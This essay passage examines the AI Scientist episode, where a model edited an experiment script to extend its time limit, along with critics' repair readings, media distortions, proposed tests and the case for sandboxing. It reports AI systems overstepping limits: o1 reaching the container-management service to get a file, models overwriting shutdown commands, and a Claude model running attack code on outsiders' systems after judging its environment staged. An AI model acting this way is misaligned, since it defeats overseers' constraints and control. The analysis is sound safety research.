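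Davidad, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, recalled Nate Soares's prediction that agents under time pressure would learn to manage their memory, and from that would learn about resources, then power-seeking and finally deception. Davidad found some comfort in the idea that an agent that jumps straight to deception is easy to spot, but added that this would hold only while the agent was unskilled. "Deception" doesn't fit the time-limit edit, though, because the model's output openly described the planned change.

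### The reply: an ordinary attempt to fix an error

A commenter under the post compared the model to junior engineers who raise a timeout, or change what a test checks, to make a failing test pass. These engineers usually aren't trying to deceive anyone, but they mistake passing the test for the goal, which is to show that the code works. The commenter thought the model's explanations sounded like those of someone who had a shallow grasp of the task and did the first thing that came to mind.

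nostalgebraist thought the behavior was even less alarming than that. A player who breaks the rules of a game is doing something different from one who makes an unusual move, and as far as anyone could tell from the prompts, the time limit was not a rule.

Jimmy Koppel gave the shortest version of the argument, which is that if Aider prompts a model to fix a time-out, the model will naturally offer to remove the limit. Scott Alexander quotes the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*.

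Chris Lu, the paper's lead author, gave the best evidence for this reading. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the model "wasn't aware of the constraints we set on it" and was just trying to debug problems or carry out its ideas. He said the team had never mentioned the two-hour limit in the prompts, which confirms what nostalgebraist had inferred from the released code. He also said the attempts to extend the limit were unsuccessful. The team's written accounts don't specify whether they worked, but if Lu was right, no experiment gained extra time this way.

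Lu also said that the model responded to the time limit by setting system alarms in Python, which neither written account mentions. Such an alarm interrupts a program after a chosen number of seconds. Programmers often use one to make a script stop itself, for example to save its results before something else shuts it down. Lu listed the alarms among the model's creative ways of getting around the limit, but an alarm can't give a script more time if an outside program is going to end it. The model may have been trying to stay within the limit. Seeing the code would settle this, but the published screenshots don't show any alarms.

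His explanation of the relaunching script is harder to accept. He described it as another way around the time limit, but the model's stated reason was to start the next experiment automatically.

The repair reading also doesn't justify the edit. A careful engineer who saw the 7,200-second limit in the error message would have asked who set it and why. The reading only explains why a model might not have done so.

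Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a language model to score responses for instrumental convergence, which it defines as developing unintended intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, that nobody explicitly requested. The edit would count under this definition if the error message meant that the experiment had to finish within the existing time limit, but not if fixing the time-out could include extending the limit.

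### What the developers made of it

*The AI Scientist* called the edits creative and noted that bypassing the experimenter's constraints has "potential implications for AI safety". It didn't spell out the implications, but cited *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues that a journal published in 2020. Clune co-wrote both papers.

The collection contains first-hand accounts of evolving programs that subverted their creators' intentions or exposed bugs nobody had noticed. In one case, which Dharna and colleagues retell, researchers wanted to stop mutations from making digital organisms reproduce faster. They tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing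 there.

These organisms didn't understand the test or want to survive it. The researchers deleted all but those that happened to play dead. The comparison therefore suggests a reading between Mowshowitz's and his critics', in which a system can defeat a safeguard without intending to, and this is still a problem for the people running it.

The AI Scientist is only loosely similar. Its language models did not learn during a run, and no process bred new versions from the ones that cheated. The repair loop was the nearest equivalent, because it accepted the first version of the script that ended without an error. If raising the limit had worked, the loop would have moved on to the next experiment as usual.

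The time-limit edit also differs from the NetHack case. The NetHack agent never reached the Oracle, but an experiment given four hours instead of two would have finished and produced real results, though it would have run longer than the team wanted. Dharna and colleagues distinguish gaming a task from breaking the constraints of an environment, and the edit fits the second category better. The language-modelling experiments in which future text leaked into the test are a clearer case of a good score without the achievement behind it, although they attracted far less attention.

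*AI Finds A Way*, whose authors include Clune and Cong Lu, is a sequel to the 2018 collection. It gives the fullest account of the AI Scientist episode retold in a research paper. According to a caption, the model changed the limit from two hours to four. The 2024 paper had described the model as trying to extend the limit "arbitrarily", which suggests a much larger increase. Four hours is also less than the six that Oshima recommended for slow machines.

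In other respects, the retelling makes the episode more dramatic than the record supports. Its heading describes the AI Scientist as breaking out of constraints, and the system's developers refer to "sneaky ways to run code for longer", but the edit wasn't sneaky because the model announced it beforehand. The developers also say the system was in a "controlled sandbox", although the 2024 paper had attributed the incidents to "minimal direct sandboxing". A caption says the edits were to the system's "own execution scripts", then describes one of them as a change to the experiment script.

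Chris Lu had told The Stack that the model didn't know about its time budget, but the developers' statement also says they "gave it a two-hour budget", which would lead readers to assume that it did. Dharna and colleagues set out to verify that their anecdotes were historically accurate. Two of the people who checked this one had helped build the system, which may be why the old wording remained.

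The collection has a good reason for including the episode. It mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers build a scenario to see whether a model will misbehave, and concentrates on behavior that turned up during other work. Nobody designed the AI Scientist's experiments to tempt a model into editing a time limit, so critics can't dismiss the result as an artifact of a contrived test. But for the same reason, nobody had set up the controls or kept the counts that a proper test would include.

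### Alexander: why explained events stop being frightening

In a September 2024 essay, Scott Alexander accepted Koppel's explanation and agreed that the event shouldn't cause excitement, but he found it interesting that such events keep happening.

He paired the AI Scientist with a test of OpenAI's model o1, then code-named Strawberry. OpenAI had asked the model to hack into a protected file, but a setup mistake made the file inaccessible. The model found another misconfigured part of the system, gained access to the software that managed the test environments, and started a new environment that gave it what it needed. OpenAI called this benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but also wrote that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking".

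Alexander then wrote that people once thought a computer would have to be intelligent to hold a conversation, beat the world chess champion or write poetry. When programs did these things, each success looked like a trick once people knew how it worked. He offered three explanations. Mimicking intelligence may be easier than anyone expected, people may be too proud to credit a machine with intelligence, or intelligence may always consist of parts that don't look intelligent. He endorsed all three and leaned towards the last.

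He argued that the same thing is happening with signs of danger, and that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". In 2010, he wrote, people would have recognized an AI as dangerous if it lied to users, did things its creators had neither programmed nor wanted, and tried to edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. AI had now done all of these, and each time the explanation was boring. He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet, and treats it as a routine job for the cybersecurity department.

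He complained that the habit makes it very hard to draw a red line in advance, but he didn't claim that people were wrong to relax. He thought it would have been silly to declare intelligence solved because of a simple chatbot in the 1960s, and he didn't want to live in fear of GPT-4 because it made up references.

The AI Scientist is a poor example for this argument, because people had a better reason than familiarity to stop worrying about it. Alexander described an AI that "hacked itself" to remove a limit on the time it had to write a good paper. In fact, the model tried to raise the time limit on single experiments, not remove it, by editing the experiment script rather than its own code. Deep Blue had still beaten the chess champion after people learned how it worked, but a closer look at the AI Scientist showed that the alarming event, an AI rewriting itself, had not happened.

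The o1 case supports his argument much better, because that model did get into a part of the system it wasn't supposed to reach, and it got the file. OpenAI's comment also shows that the two main readings of such events are compatible. A model can seek extra access during routine troubleshooting because that access is useful, which is how instrumental convergence would look in a system that didn't seek power for its own sake.

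### How the story spread

The press mostly took its wording from Sakana AI, whose announcement had referred to the system's "own code" and "own execution script". Slashdot published *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (2024) on 14 August, the day after the announcement. One reader objected that infinite recursion used to be called a bug. Another called extending the timeout the most brainless way to fix a time-out, and noted that nobody had given the model any constraints on what it could edit. The same reader complained that the company had never called the behavior unexpected. This was wrong, since Sakana AI had promised readers "interesting and unexpected things" in its announcement.

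The Stack published the most useful interview about the episode, but also some of the least accurate writing. Its article describes a "rogue" model that "rebooted systems", but only an experiment script restarted. It lists writing code among the model's misdeeds, although the model was built to write code. It also attributes to experts the view that the AI's behavior was "chilling". The closest quotation in the article is from Andrew Bolster of Synopsys, a software company. He was concerned that the developers had let an agent run arbitrary code on what looked like production machines, which is a criticism of the developers, not the model.

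Later accounts strayed further from what happened. In *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations*, Talk Android wrote that the system had modified its "own underlying code", and other accounts described an attempt to escape human control.

| Source | Description | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot | Modified "its own code" | Proposed a change to the experiment script |
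| The Stack | "Rebooted systems" | The experiment script kept launching itself |
| Astral Codex Ten | "Hacked itself to remove the limit" | Tried to raise the limit on an experiment |
| Talk Android | Modified its "own underlying code" | The same change to the experiment script |
| Dharna and colleagues | Ran in a "controlled sandbox" | Had "minimal direct sandboxing" |

Commentators who called the episode an escape were wrong by any careful definition. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, reserves "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. It distinguishes this from single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings, and argues that loss of control would require both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them against oversight. The AI Scientist's team stopped its runaway processes by hand. The episode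 is at most evidence about propensity, and only if the model knew it was overriding someone's decision.

The corrections spread less widely than the story, appearing in a comment thread, one paragraph of a news article and a quotation on a blog. Under Mowshowitz's post, a commenter argued that people who are pessimistic about AI rarely check claims that support their own side. Another denied this and said they had started writing a similar correction but stopped because nostalgebraist had already made the main points.

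### What evidence would separate the readings

The simplest test is to tell the model that the limit is fixed and run the experiments again. A few other changes to the setup would also help:

| Change to the setup | If the model was only fixing an error | If it was seeking time as a resource |
|---|---|---|
| State that the limit is fixed | It shortens the experiment | It keeps trying to extend the limit, perhaps less openly |
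| State the limit before the first run | It plans a smaller experiment | It raises the limit in advance |
| Make the experiment run out of memory | It cuts memory use | It looks for more memory |
| Provide a way to request more time | It makes a request and accepts a refusal | It takes the time whatever the answer |

The memory test may be the most informative because it doesn't depend on whether the model obeys instructions. Programmers usually fix an out-of-memory error by processing fewer examples at once, which uses less memory. The easy fix for a time limit inside the script is to raise it, which lets the script use more time. A model that always chose the easy fix would therefore appear to conserve memory but seek more time. Both kinds of error probably came up in the original runs, and counting the model's responses would take little work if the logs still exist.

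A model that stopped editing the limit in the fixed-limit test might not have been seeking extra time, or it might have been seeking it but obeyed the instruction. Continued editing would be stronger evidence that it was seeking time, but mid-2024 models also overlooked instructions by accident. The model's written reasoning would help, because a note such as "the limit is fixed, but I can avoid it by starting a new process" would be very hard to explain as an oversight.

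Researchers have since run a similar test on a different behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models worked through math problems and learned partway that they were about to be shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases despite an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses what happened when Schlatter and colleagues made their instructions clearer. When told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4, a model from xAI, still avoided it 67% of the time. When told that shutdown took priority over literally anything else, it avoided shutdown 2% of the time. Most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

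If the AI Scientist's models behaved similarly, clear instructions would eliminate most of the edits, but a few might remain. The test would need enough time-outs to detect them. If 2% of time-outs led to an edit, fifty time-outs would have about a 36% chance of producing none (0.98^50).

A more recent case suggests what knowing disregard looks like. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts a security exercise in which a Claude model considered an action that would affect real computers. The model wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead, and the code ran on fifteen systems belonging to outsiders. In the AI Scientist screenshots, by contrast, the model never mentioned a rule, a person who might object or a reason to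 think the limit didn't count.

### Why a harmless cause still supports sandboxing

The commenter who compared the model to a junior engineer added that its reasons might not matter much, because the barrier is gone whether the model understood it or just removed an obstacle to a successful result.

A terabyte of checkpoints fills a disk whether the model saved them deliberately or because of a coding error. But the cause matters for predicting what the model will do next. A clear instruction should mostly fix a misunderstanding, whereas a model that is trying to get more time might respond to the same instruction by hiding its edits.

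But instructions can only cover what people think of in advance. Dharna and colleagues give an example from nuclear fusion, in which researchers trained a program to control the magnetic coils that hold a plasma in place. The program succeeded, partly by using coils meant for another purpose. This put so much strain on the machine that the physicists asked the researchers never to do it again. No engineer would have used those coils that way, so nobody had thought to forbid it. The researchers solved the problem by removing the program's access to those coils and retraining it. Moving a time limit out of the script a model can edit is the same kind of solution.

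Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist at Lancaster University who also runs a security company, told The Stack that ordinary software could have caused the same trouble, and that any system with extensive privileges poses the same risks. His explanation makes the episode less mysterious but strengthens the case for isolation. Organizations restrict untested programs because bugs are common, even when they have no evidence that a program is malicious. An agent that writes hundreds of new scripts will eventually write a bad one. If one idea in 200 led to a runaway script, a batch of 515 ideas would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one.

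Sandberg thought it reasonable for developers to accept some risk while exploring what a system can do, but he worried that they might get used to working that way. He compared this to the history of computing, where people built for capability first and have found it very hard to add security afterwards.

The cause affects how strong the sandbox has to be. Simple limits that the model couldn't edit would have been enough to contain the AI Scientist's mistakes, since none of them involved looking for a way out. Those limits might not contain a model that looks for one. In OpenAI's test, for example, o1 got its file through a misconfigured service that managed the containers.
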